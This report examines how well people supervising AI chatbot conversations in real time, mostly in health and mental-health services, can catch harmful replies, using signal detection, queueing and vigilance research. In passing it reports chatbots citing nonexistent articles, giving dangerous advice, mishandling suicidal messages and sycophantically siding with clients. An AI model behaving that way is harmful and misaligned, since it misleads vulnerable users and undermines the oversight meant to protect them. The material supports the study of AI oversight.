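# What Real-Time Human Supervision of AI Conversations Can and Cannot Catch

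## What it means to supervise a conversation live

Live supervision of an AI conversation means that a person follows the exchange between a user and an AI system as it happens and can change or stop it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, before an appointment. Each patient shared their screen on a video call so that a physician elsewhere could read every line, with the physician's camera and microphone off. If the chatbot wrote something dangerous, or the patient typed that they wanted to hurt themselves, the physician could come back onto the call and end the chat.

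Older health chatbots picked their replies from text that designers had written in advance, so someone could check every sentence before users saw it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can check its answers beforehand. This has led to interest in having a person watch conversations as they happen. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but live monitoring is still uncommon in practice. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 mental health chatbots, and most of the studies it covered reported no human monitoring during use.

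### Four arrangements

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. These differ mainly in whether the person reads a message before the user does, at the same time, or later.

In silent watching, the supervisor sees each message at the same time as the user, so the supervisor cannot prevent the first bad one. If the AI tells a patient that their chest pain is probably heartburn, the patient reads this when the supervising physician does. The physician can still block the next message and keep the patient from acting on the first. ExpandXR, a system in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, worked in much the same way outside a text chat. It placed AI characters in augmented-reality exposure exercises, and a therapist observed throughout and could lower the intensity or end the scene.

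Under approval before sending, the user sees an AI message only after a person has approved it. This is the only arrangement in which a person can keep a bad message from the user altogether, but it makes the user wait. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a partial version that avoids most of the waiting. A version of AMIE asks the patient about symptoms and history on its own, but it may not deliver a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It drafts those for a physician, who edits the draft and then either signs the message or follows up with the patient directly. The physician doesn't review the questions before they are sent, so if the AI failed to ask about an urgent symptom, the physician would learn of it only after the interview.

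In review after sending, the user sees each message at once, and a person reads it minutes or hours later. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alan, a French health insurer, ran its chatbot Mo this way. A doctor had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a bad one from the patient. A doctor who hid a message had to take over, which in this field means replacing the AI and talking to the person directly. All of this is correction, because it happens after the message is sent. Patients replied in a median of 1.1 minutes, so a patient could read a wrong message, reply to it and get several more before the doctor's rating was due. A single product can also switch between arrangements within an afternoon. Alan's doctors could stop Mo at any point, so a doctor who read along during a conversation was doing silent watching for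 as long as she kept reading.

The last arrangement is review on alert, in which a person looks at a conversation only when software or a user has flagged it. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to clients between therapy sessions. Each client message goes to two language models at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply, and the other checks the message for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If it finds a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis-line details and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Only the software can hold back a reply, because the alert reaches the therapist after the pause. The second model checks for danger in what the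 client writes, so a poor reply to an ordinary message may not raise an alert. A person then reads that reply only if the therapist, who can view her clients' coaching conversations, happens to open that one, or if a later quality review selects it.

Strictly speaking, only silent watching and approval before sending are live supervision. The other two matter here because companies tend to adopt them as the number of conversations grows, and because people often describe them in the same words as live supervision.

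### The four steps of a catch

A supervisor can catch a problem only if it shows in the text and she reads that text, judges it a problem, and acts in time. These four conditions condense a framework from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which treats monitoring as a search for cues. Overseers need to have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that works in the situation.

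Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to use for a sore knee and does not mention that he takes a blood thinner. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which raises his risk of bleeding. The advice looks ordinary to anyone reading along, and reading more closely would not help, because the blood thinner never comes up in the conversation. A supervisor who also had his medical record open might catch the danger.

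Suppose he does mention the blood thinner. The supervisor may miss the ibuprofen because she has a second conversation open or is skimming a long reply. She may read the sentence and let it pass because she thinks two days of a low dose will do no harm, or because the rest of the reply was so competent that she has stopped checking. Researchers call the latter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Or she may see the problem but act too late. The time from the harmful message to the moment her action takes effect is the intervention latency, and it includes her hesitation as well as her typing. Some supervisors have no stop button, or no clear permission to press it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no real means of doing so.

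Small weaknesses add up across the steps. If a supervisor succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten, she catches about two problems in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The steps also need largely different remedies. Training may improve her judgement, but it can't supply a fact the user never typed.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A miss is a real problem that the supervisor does not flag. A false alarm is a harmless message or conversation that she flags. The base rate is how often real problems occur among everything she sees.

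The share of a supervisor's flags that are right depends on the base rate of harmful messages as well as on her skill. Suppose she reads 1,000 AI messages, of which 10 are harmful. She flags 8 of the 10, a miss rate of 20%, and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Only 8 of her 107 flags are right, about one in thirteen. If 100 of the 1,000 messages were harmful and her miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, she would make 170 flags and 80 of them would be right, nearly half.

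It is easy to look good on one of these measures alone. A supervisor who flags everything never misses, and one who flags nothing is right about 99% of the messages in the first example. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the point that a test which counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It borrows its remedy from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell bad from good (sensitivity) from how readily they raise a flag (the criterion). With $H$ for the share of real problems flagged and $F$ for the false alarm rate, sensitivity is

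$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The supervisor above has $H = 0.8$ and $F = 0.1$, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.1. A jumpier colleague who flags 90% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones also scores about 2.1. She is no better at telling them apart. She flags sooner, and in the first example that buys one extra catch for 99 extra false alarms.

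Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The developers of Clare, one of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, deliberately set its filter to flag too much and had people review what it flagged. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot in which 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician reviewed all the alerts and found none serious enough for a phone call, which is roughly what one would expect from a sensitive filter and users who were not in acute trouble. But false alarms can also do harm. Grow Therapy's software interrupted people who described panic-like symptoms and sent them to crisis resources they did not need, until clinicians noticed and had the threshold changed.

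Misses are much harder to count than false alarms because nobody flagged them. To find them, someone has to read what the supervisor let through. Grow Therapy's clinicians do a version of this by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. Without that step, a week with no interventions could mean that the AI was safe or that the supervisor wasn't paying attention.

### What the supervisor is looking for

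The most familiar kind of problem is false or dangerous advice, such as a wrong dose, a missed referral or an invented fact. One chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review cited articles that do not exist. A supervisor needs to know the subject to spot such errors, so a nurse and a cardiologist reading the same transcript will flag different lines.

A user can be in acute danger even when the AI has done nothing wrong, and the signs are in the user's own words. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that during a test of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

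Another failure is a poor response to distress, where the AI's reply is wrong because of the message it answers. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance that would have been fine for someone who'd had a bad day at work, and it did not direct the user to emergency care.

Slow harm builds over many messages or sessions, none of them alarming alone. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran the Therabot trial, names unhealthy dependence among the risks of unsupervised AI in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Scult and colleagues give a shorter example, a mock conversation written to test their scoring. A client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach sympathises, calls the friendship unhealthy, agrees that the friend's illness is not the client's problem, and finally endorses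 a break. Several of these replies could seem kind when read alone, but together they talk the client out of a friendship without ever asking about the friend's side. A supervisor who judges each message separately may never see a clear point to interrupt, and one who joins halfway through has even less context.

### Why therapists and crisis lines, and where the comparison fails

Supervisors in therapy training and on crisis lines have listened in on difficult conversations for decades. Family therapists began observing sessions through one-way mirrors in the 1950s, as Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek recount in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), and later found ways to communicate with the therapist mid-session. Much as in the Boston clinic, a person in need is talking to someone who may get it wrong, and a third party has to decide whether to break in.

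A chatbot's supervisor has the advantage of a complete transcript. Much ordinary supervision relies on what trainees remember and choose to report, and Böhm and colleagues cite studies in which many trainees admitted keeping suspected mistakes to themselves out of shame or uncertainty. But the chatbot's supervisor has only the transcript. Daniel Barron, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, counts tone of voice and shifts in body language among the things a psychiatrist learns to read, and typed text has neither.

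A more obvious difference is speed. A trainee pauses to listen and think, which gives the supervisor time to think too. In Lizée and colleagues' study, the median reply took 0.2 minutes in conversations where patients were offered Mo, compared with 4.8 minutes where they had only human doctors. An AI can also hold far more conversations than a trainee, who sees one client at a time. Grow Therapy's coach held about 350,000 in ten months, more than a thousand a day.

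The last difference is what a correction achieves. Supervisors of trainees protect the client, but they also teach. In the Austrian programme that Böhm and colleagues describe, trainees review their own session before hearing from the group and the instructors, so that in time they develop an "inner supervisor". A good interruption therefore helps the trainee's later clients as well as the current one. A physician who stops a chatbot protects only the current patient, because although the chatbot may take a correction into account for the rest of that conversation, the next patient gets the same system unless somebody changes it. Barron says he learns from his patients and his own decisions, and he considers this kind of learning still a significant challenge for AI tools.

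Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight, which involves changing the system, from real-time oversight of single outputs. At Grow Therapy, clinicians reading past conversations noticed that the AI coach was siding with clients in their quarrels. The team found that this was partly because the model could see so much earlier conversation that it absorbed the client's version of events, so they reduced how much it could see. Someone watching a single chat could not have made that change, which applied to every client who used the coach afterwards.

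## How delay, workload and rarity limit what a supervisor can catch

A supervisor watching a single chat can protect the user, even though she cannot fix the system behind it. Her success depends on her judgement, how fast the conversation moves, how many others she has open, and how rare problems are. Simple models of the last three factors show where even a skilled and willing supervisor falls short. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and a real service would have to use its own.

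### How long help takes to arrive

Intervention latency has four parts:

$$L = t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The total delay, $L$, starts when the harmful message appears and ends when the chat has stopped or the supervisor's own words have reached the user. It includes the wait before she starts reading and the time she takes to read the message, decide whether to step in, and act. Dividing $L$ by the time one exchange takes (a message from the user and a reply from the AI) and rounding down gives the number of further AI replies the user receives before the intervention takes effect.

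If a chat has one exchange every 80 seconds, close to the pace Lizée and colleagues recorded at Alan, and a supervisor needs 37.5 seconds to read, 20 to decide and 15 to act, she needs 72.5 seconds in total. If this is her only conversation and she starts reading at once, she stops the chat just before the next reply. If she is busy elsewhere and starts 40 seconds late, the user gets one more reply. A total delay of 15 minutes would let through 11 more replies, although Alan's chats averaged only about four AI messages, so many would already be over.

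The pace of the conversation matters as much as the supervisor's speed. If a user answers "ok, and then?" in ten seconds and the chatbot replies in twelve, they complete an exchange every 22 seconds. A supervisor who could just keep up with a slower conversation would now be three replies behind.

Counting replies also leaves out what the user does away from the screen. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) sets out a design for controlling software agents that take actions such as placing orders. It compares the time a request waits for a human with the action's "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than the window, the oversight is too slow, however good the human is. The same test works for advice. A man who reads that he can safely double his dose may swallow the tablets within a minute, while one who reads that he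 can drop a daily medicine may have until tomorrow morning before he misses a dose. A supervisor who takes five minutes to respond would reach only the second man in time.

### How many conversations one person can read

If a supervisor takes $r$ seconds to read one exchange and each conversation produces a new exchange every $c$ seconds, the supervisor can read at most $c/r$ conversations in full.

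There is good evidence on reading speed, $r$. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. If an exchange is 150 words long, a supervisor reading at 240 words a minute needs 37.5 seconds to read it. If each conversation produces an exchange every 80 seconds, the supervisor can follow at most 80/37.5, or about two conversations. A slow reader at 175 words a minute could follow 1.6 and a fast one at 300 could follow 2.7, so hiring fast readers would not raise the limit much.

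A supervisor assigned ten conversations can therefore read about a fifth of the text. If she catches 80% of the problems in what she reads, and problems are spread evenly, she catches about 17% of them overall. Nearly all of her misses are in messages she never opened, so more training in spotting errors would hardly help.

Even two conversations is a generous estimate, because those reading speeds come from people reading to understand, while a supervisor reads to find mistakes. Brysbaert describes some old American tests in which students had to mark a word that spoilt the sense of each short paragraph. They read easy text at about 310 words a minute. On college-level text they read 212 words a minute in one test and between 130 and 154 in another, partly because the wrong words were harder to notice. At 130 words a minute, a supervisor would need 69 seconds to read 150 words and could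 barely keep up with one conversation. Unlike a supervisor, the students also knew that every paragraph contained an error.

The limit also leaves no time for anything except reading. A supervisor who moves between chats has to recall who each person is and what they said. If she takes over one conversation for five minutes, the other continues without her for three or four exchanges.

A company can raise the limit without hiring anyone by making its AI write less. If an exchange were 50 words long and the pace stayed the same, one person could follow about six conversations. Shorter replies may prompt users to answer faster, though, which would reduce the gain.

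### Waiting in a queue

The $c/r$ limit is how much a supervisor could read if messages arrived evenly. In practice, four users may write in the same half minute after a lull in which she had nothing to do, and she cannot recover the idle time. Queues therefore form well before her average workload reaches the limit.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. In their formula the mean wait before a review begins is

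$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+v}{2} \times r$$

where $\rho$ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work fills, $r$ is now the mean time for a review, and $v$ measures how much review times vary. If every review takes equally long, $v$ is 0. If most are short and a few are long, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, $v$ is 1 and the middle term drops out. With $r$ at 37.5 seconds, the mean wait at 50% load is also 37.5 seconds. At 90% load it is nine times as long, about 340 seconds.

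The table adds the 72.5 seconds assumed above for reading, deciding and acting, and keeps the pace of one exchange every 80 seconds.

| Load | Mean wait | Mean wait plus 72.5 seconds | Further AI replies before help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 seconds | 110 seconds | 1 |
| 80% | 150 seconds | 223 seconds | 2 |
| 90% | 338 seconds | 410 seconds | 5 |
| 95% | 713 seconds | 785 seconds | 9 |

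If a reviewer is busy for 80% of her shift instead of 50%, the user gets one extra bad reply, and going from 90% to 95% adds four. Leaving her idle for a tenth of her shift keeps the wait under six minutes, so a manager who fills that time with more work will lengthen the wait.

The formula assumes that messages arrive at random and independently, that one person reviews them, and that the load stays below 100%. At full load the queue grows without end. The formula gives long-run averages, so waits will be longer during a busy half hour. Waits also depend on how much review times vary, which $v$ measures. If every review took exactly 37.5 seconds, the waits would be half as long, and if occasional long takeovers raised $v$ to 3, they would double. The assumption of random arrivals works well when a supervisor reviews messages from a large pool of users. It works badly when she has only two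 or three chats, because a chat can't produce another AI reply until its user writes again. Messages then arrive more evenly, and the waits are shorter than those in the table.

Supervisors who share work can help each other when one is swamped, but this may reduce delays only slightly. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (2022) simulated operators who each chat with several clients. Clients waited slightly less when two operators shared eight clients than when one operator handled four. Larger teams added little, and the gain almost vanished when waits were already long.

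A long queue may also change how carefully people check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer estimates at a glance how likely each draft is to contain an error, and reads it properly only if the risk passes a threshold. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the threshold rises as the queue gets longer. In one of their worked cases, the threshold rose from about 11% to about 33% when risky drafts became more common. The reviewer would then approve a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong without reading it properly. She does this to minimise the combined harm from errors and delay, not because she is tired or lazy. The result depends on how much weight Bartolucci and Vivo gave to each. A clinic that counted a missed overdose as vastly worse than a slow reply would get a much lower threshold, but a supervisor whose manager tracks only her response times has an incentive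 to read fewer drafts properly.

### Why most flags are false when problems are rare

In the models so far, the supervisor recognizes a problem whenever she reads the message containing it, but many problems are less clear than that. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates signal detection theory with the task of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl more on average, but some hardly scowl at all, and some people scowl hard when they are only concentrating. Wherever an observer sets her criterion for calling a face angry, she will miss some angry faces, mistake some calm ones for angry, or both.

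Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same theory for people who look for errors in AI output. Applied to supervision, the theory assumes that each message gives the supervisor an impression of how wrong it looks. Harmful messages look worse on average, but the bell curves for harmful and harmless messages overlap. Sensitivity ($d'$) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Better training, a patient's record on the screen or more time to read could increase this distance. Telling the supervisor to "be more careful" may only move her criterion.

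Now assume 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The supervisor reads them all, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. She catches 80 harmful messages, misses 20 and raises 1,998 false alarms (2% of 99,900), so only about 4% of her 2,078 flags are right. She is good at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Her $d'$ is about 2.9, well above the 2.1 of the supervisor who read 1,000 messages. Most of her flags are wrong because there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one.

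In general, with $b$ for the base rate, $H$ for the share of real problems flagged and $F$ for the false alarm rate,

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

For half the supervisor's flags to be right, her false alarm rate must be about $b$ times $H$, which here is 0.08%, or one harmless message in 1,250.

She could get fewer false alarms by moving her criterion. The next table keeps her sensitivity fixed and changes only how readily she flags.

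| Criterion | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 95 | 5 | 9,990 | 1% |
| As above | 80 | 20 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Flags reluctantly | 42 | 58 | 100 | 30% |

A supervisor who is reluctant to flag messages looks far more reliable to her colleagues because they see only her flags, but she misses more than half of the harmful messages. To catch 80 and still have half her flags right, she would need a $d'$ of about 4, which means harmful messages would have to be much easier to tell from harmless ones.

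Some dangers may be even rarer than one in a thousand. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same hit and false alarm rates as before, about one flag in 50 would be correct for suicidal thoughts or intent, and about one in 250 for psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's figures describe the general public using a general chatbot, so a service for people with depression should expect higher rates. They also measure signs of trouble in users, not how often the AI replies badly.

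Two assumptions in this model are questionable. The first is that each message is either harmful or not, and that someone could say which. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in mental health conversations were acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Langer and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which is that an overseer checking for unfair outputs must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say what she missed. Some of the 1,998 false alarms might therefore be messages that another competent clinician would also have flagged. The second assumption is that the supervisor is as alert at message 90,000 as at message 9, which experiments on lapses of attention give good reason to doubt.

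### How to measure misses

The supervisor's log records the 80 problems she caught but not how many she missed. A checker can look for misses by reading a random sample of what she let through, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do, but this is slow when problems are rare. In the example above, 20 of the roughly 97,900 messages she did not flag are harmful. A checker who recognised every miss would read about 4,900 messages on average to find one, which would take about 51 hours at 37.5 seconds a message.

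Planted test cases avoid this. The service writes harmful messages, mixes them with real ones and counts how many the supervisor flags. If she flags 16 of 20, her estimated miss rate is 20%. With only 20 cases, that estimate is rough, and her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

The estimate also depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real problems. The supervisor will look better than she is if they are easier to spot, and worse if the testers choose the hardest cases they can think of. OpenAI faces the same problem when it tests its models. Because dangerous conversations are so rare in ordinary use, it also runs tests on scenarios chosen because they are likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

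Another drawback of planting is that it changes the supervisor's job. A hundred planted messages among 100,000 would double the number of harmful ones, and people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The service cannot insert a dangerous reply into a real patient's chat, so it has to invent whole conversations, which supervisors may learn to recognise.

If two people read the same conversations independently, a supervisor can use their results to estimate how many problems were missed, without planting test cases. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

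Suppose that Maya and Tom read the same transcripts without conferring. Maya flags 12 real problems, Tom flags 10, and 6 of these are the same. Maya therefore found 6 of Tom's 10, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the problems too, then her 12 are 60% of the total, and the total is 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together, the two supervisors flagged 16 different problems (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 that neither of them saw. With numbers this small, one shared flag more or less changes the estimate noticeably. It would be 24 if they had shared 5 flags and 17 if they had shared 7.

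The method assumes that Maya is as likely to find a problem Tom missed as one he found. In practice, they will often miss the same problems. Suppose there are 30 problems, and 10 of them are drug interactions that neither reader has learned about. They flag 12 and 10 problems as before, with the same 6 in common, so their estimate of the total is still 20. Both have actually missed 14 problems, and they could not discover that number by rereading.

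Two readers can underestimate how many problems they missed even if each has some chance of catching every problem. Suppose there are 20 problems, 10 obvious ones that each reader catches 90% of the time and 10 subtle ones that each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reader flags 11 problems and 8.5 of these are flagged by both, which gives an estimate of about 14 problems in total. Since they have flagged 13 or 14 different problems between them, they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had actually missed six or seven.

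False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If Tom flags several harmless messages that Maya rightly ignores, the overlap looks small and the estimated total goes up. Someone therefore has to decide which flags are real before calculating the estimate. Choosing readers with different expertise, such as a pharmacist and a psychologist, also helps because they are less likely to miss the same problems. But both may still miss harm that builds gradually if they judge messages one at a time.

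### Skimming, sorting and approving

A supervisor with ten conversations will probably skim rather than read two and ignore eight. Brysbaert reports that Carver, an American reading researcher, put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert doubts that readers have such distinct modes, except for the difference between reading a text and scanning it. If the 450 figure is right, she can skim 150 words in 20 seconds, which raises the limit from two conversations to four and her coverage of the ten from 21% to 40%.

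Skimming lets the supervisor cover more conversations, but she notices a smaller share of the problems in them. Full reading caught about 17% of all problems, so skimming does better if she notices more than 43% of the problems in the conversations she skims. That seems plausible when a user writes about wanting to die, but doubtful when a dose has a misplaced decimal point. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that checking has diminishing returns and that some errors remain however much one checks. If so, skimming every conversation may well catch more problems than reading a fifth of them thoroughly.

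In automatic sorting, software reads every message and passes on only those that look suspicious. If it passes on 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, the supervisor gets 5,085 out of 100,000 messages, and reading them takes her 53 hours instead of 1,042. Nearly 2% of what she reads is harmful, up from 0.1%. If she performs as before, she catches 72 of the 90 harmful messages and raises about 100 false alarms, so 42% of her flags are correct. The improvement is large, but these figures somewhat overstate it, because harmless messages that fool the software are likely to fool her too.

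The software doesn't pass on ten of the harmful messages, so no supervisor can catch them. Together with the 18 she overlooks, that makes 28 misses, compared with 20 if she could read all 100,000 messages. Lowering the software's threshold would send her some of the ten, but Besanson points out that the threshold can't be set independently of staffing. If the service has 60 hours of supervisor time for these 5,085 messages, she is busy 88% of the time and messages wait nearly five minutes on average. If a more sensitive setting passed on 6,000 messages, reviewing them would take 62.5 hours and her backlog would keep growing.

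If the supervisor must approve each draft before it is sent, a harmful draft that she stops does no damage while it waits, but all the other drafts wait too. With ten conversations and 37.5 seconds for each draft, she reaches each conversation once every 375 seconds. If the user and the AI together take 80 of those seconds to produce the next draft, the user waits about five minutes for each reply. Patients at Alan who had only human doctors waited about as long, so the AI would have lost its speed advantage.

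The same bottleneck appears wherever several AI systems depend on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that have both paused with questions for the same developer, and studies which waiting questions the person should answer first. It also considers having agents ask early so they can do other work while they wait. A simpler way to reduce a supervisor's workload is to have the chatbot ask for approval less often. The version of AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* interviews the patient without asking for approval and submits only its medical advice to the physician. If an interview took ten exchanges, the physician would make one decision instead of ten, though the final draft would take longer to check.

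Requiring a supervisor to approve each message before it is sent does not solve the problem of rarity. A supervisor who misses 20 harmful messages in 100 will approve those 20, and the patient may trust them more because a doctor has signed them. She will also hold back or rewrite the 1,998 harmless replies she wrongly flags, while other replies wait for her review.

A service that uses approval also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In one of Besanson's examples, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and cancels it if no manager has replied. Letting unanswered orders through would remove the check when the managers were busiest. Cancelling is a safe default for a purchase order, but sending nothing is not safe when someone has just typed that they have chest pain. A chat service would therefore need a reply that clinicians had approved in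 advance, such as one giving the emergency number, to send when the time runs out.

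## Experiments on fatigue and on watching for rare events

The calculations above assume that a supervisor is as alert at the end of her shift as at the start, and that she recognises a rare problem as readily as a common one. Psychologists have been testing both assumptions since the 1940s, and have usually found that people become less alert over time and miss rare problems more often than common ones. Most of the tests used clocks, lights or letters on a screen, so they are a better guide to the direction of a supervisor's errors than to their size.

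### How detection falls during a watch

The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, to study why radar operators on long watches missed signals. He built the Clock Test, a simulated radar display on which a pointer moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched it for two hours and reported each double step they noticed. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

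Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three of them, in which watchers had about 30 signals an hour to find. The share they detected fell from about 85% to about 75% in one laboratory, and from about 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

Watchers with a lot to monitor can also slow down over time. In a two-hour study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, 48 men monitored a simulated air traffic display with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. Only the men with 16 took longer to respond as the session went on, mostly because very long delays became more common. A supervisor with too many chats open might likewise respond to most problems promptly but to a few far too late, and an average response time would hide those delays.

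It is less clear whether a tired watcher loses sensitivity or only applies a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* describes several reversals in this debate. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded that watchers consistently become stricter and seldom lose sensitivity. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. When a watcher on such a task becomes stricter, her hits drop but her false alarms can barely fall, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if hers hasn't changed.

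Thomson and colleagues tested their objection with words, so their experiment was closer to reading than most. People watched a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional names of other animals, which led to false alarms. Comparing responses to the two kinds of animal showed that people had become stricter over time but no worse at telling them apart. Other researchers think that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier evidence, and a 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which the watcher does not respond at all. Telling a supervisor to flag more readily might correct a strict criterion, but it would not prevent lapses.

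Part of the decline in detection during a session may come from changing expectations rather than fatigue. Craig, who analysed 30 published studies in 1978, argued that people begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. If he is right, an experienced supervisor might show little decline during a shift because she already expects to find nothing at the start. A manager who compared her first hour with her fourth would see steady performance and could wrongly conclude that she was missing very little.

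### Overload or boredom

The part that is fatigue has two main explanations, which *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) calls overload and underload. On the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. On the underload account, watching is so dull that people start responding automatically and their minds wander.

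Each explanation has some support. Detection falls faster in tasks that make people hold more in memory, as overload predicts, and in the FAA study only the men with the most aircraft slowed down. But if people are bored, giving them a reason to care should help, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the prospect of money did. A compromise explanation is that the supply of attention stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this idea and found that vigilance and control declined together. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as a central open question.

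Both explanations could apply to the same supervisor on different days. On a quiet night with one slow chat, she is probably at risk of boredom, and a second chat might help her pay attention to the first. On a busy afternoon with six chats, she has to remember six people's histories, and a seventh would make that harder.

### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

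The effect occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like, so it is especially relevant to chats, where messages stay on the screen. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. The attention researcher Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay in view. A supervisor whose attention drifts may therefore still find the harmful message when she looks back, though perhaps three replies late. But she can miss a rare problem even while looking straight at it with plenty of time. In a text chat, then, fatigue may mostly lengthen the intervention latency, while rarity raises the miss rate.

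People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals and had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that the overall rate of harm can be a misleading guide to what a supervisor will catch. If one message in a hundred is harmful but only one in ten thousand involves a dangerous drug combination, a supervisor may be good at catching the familiar problems and poor at catching the drug combination.

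Working professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the laboratory by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

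This is unusually good evidence because the radiologists were doing their real job and did not notice the planted cases. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, the opposite of what happened. It might also have made them more willing to report a doubtful shadow as cancer, since no healthy woman would be called back for tests.

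### A stricter criterion or an unfinished search

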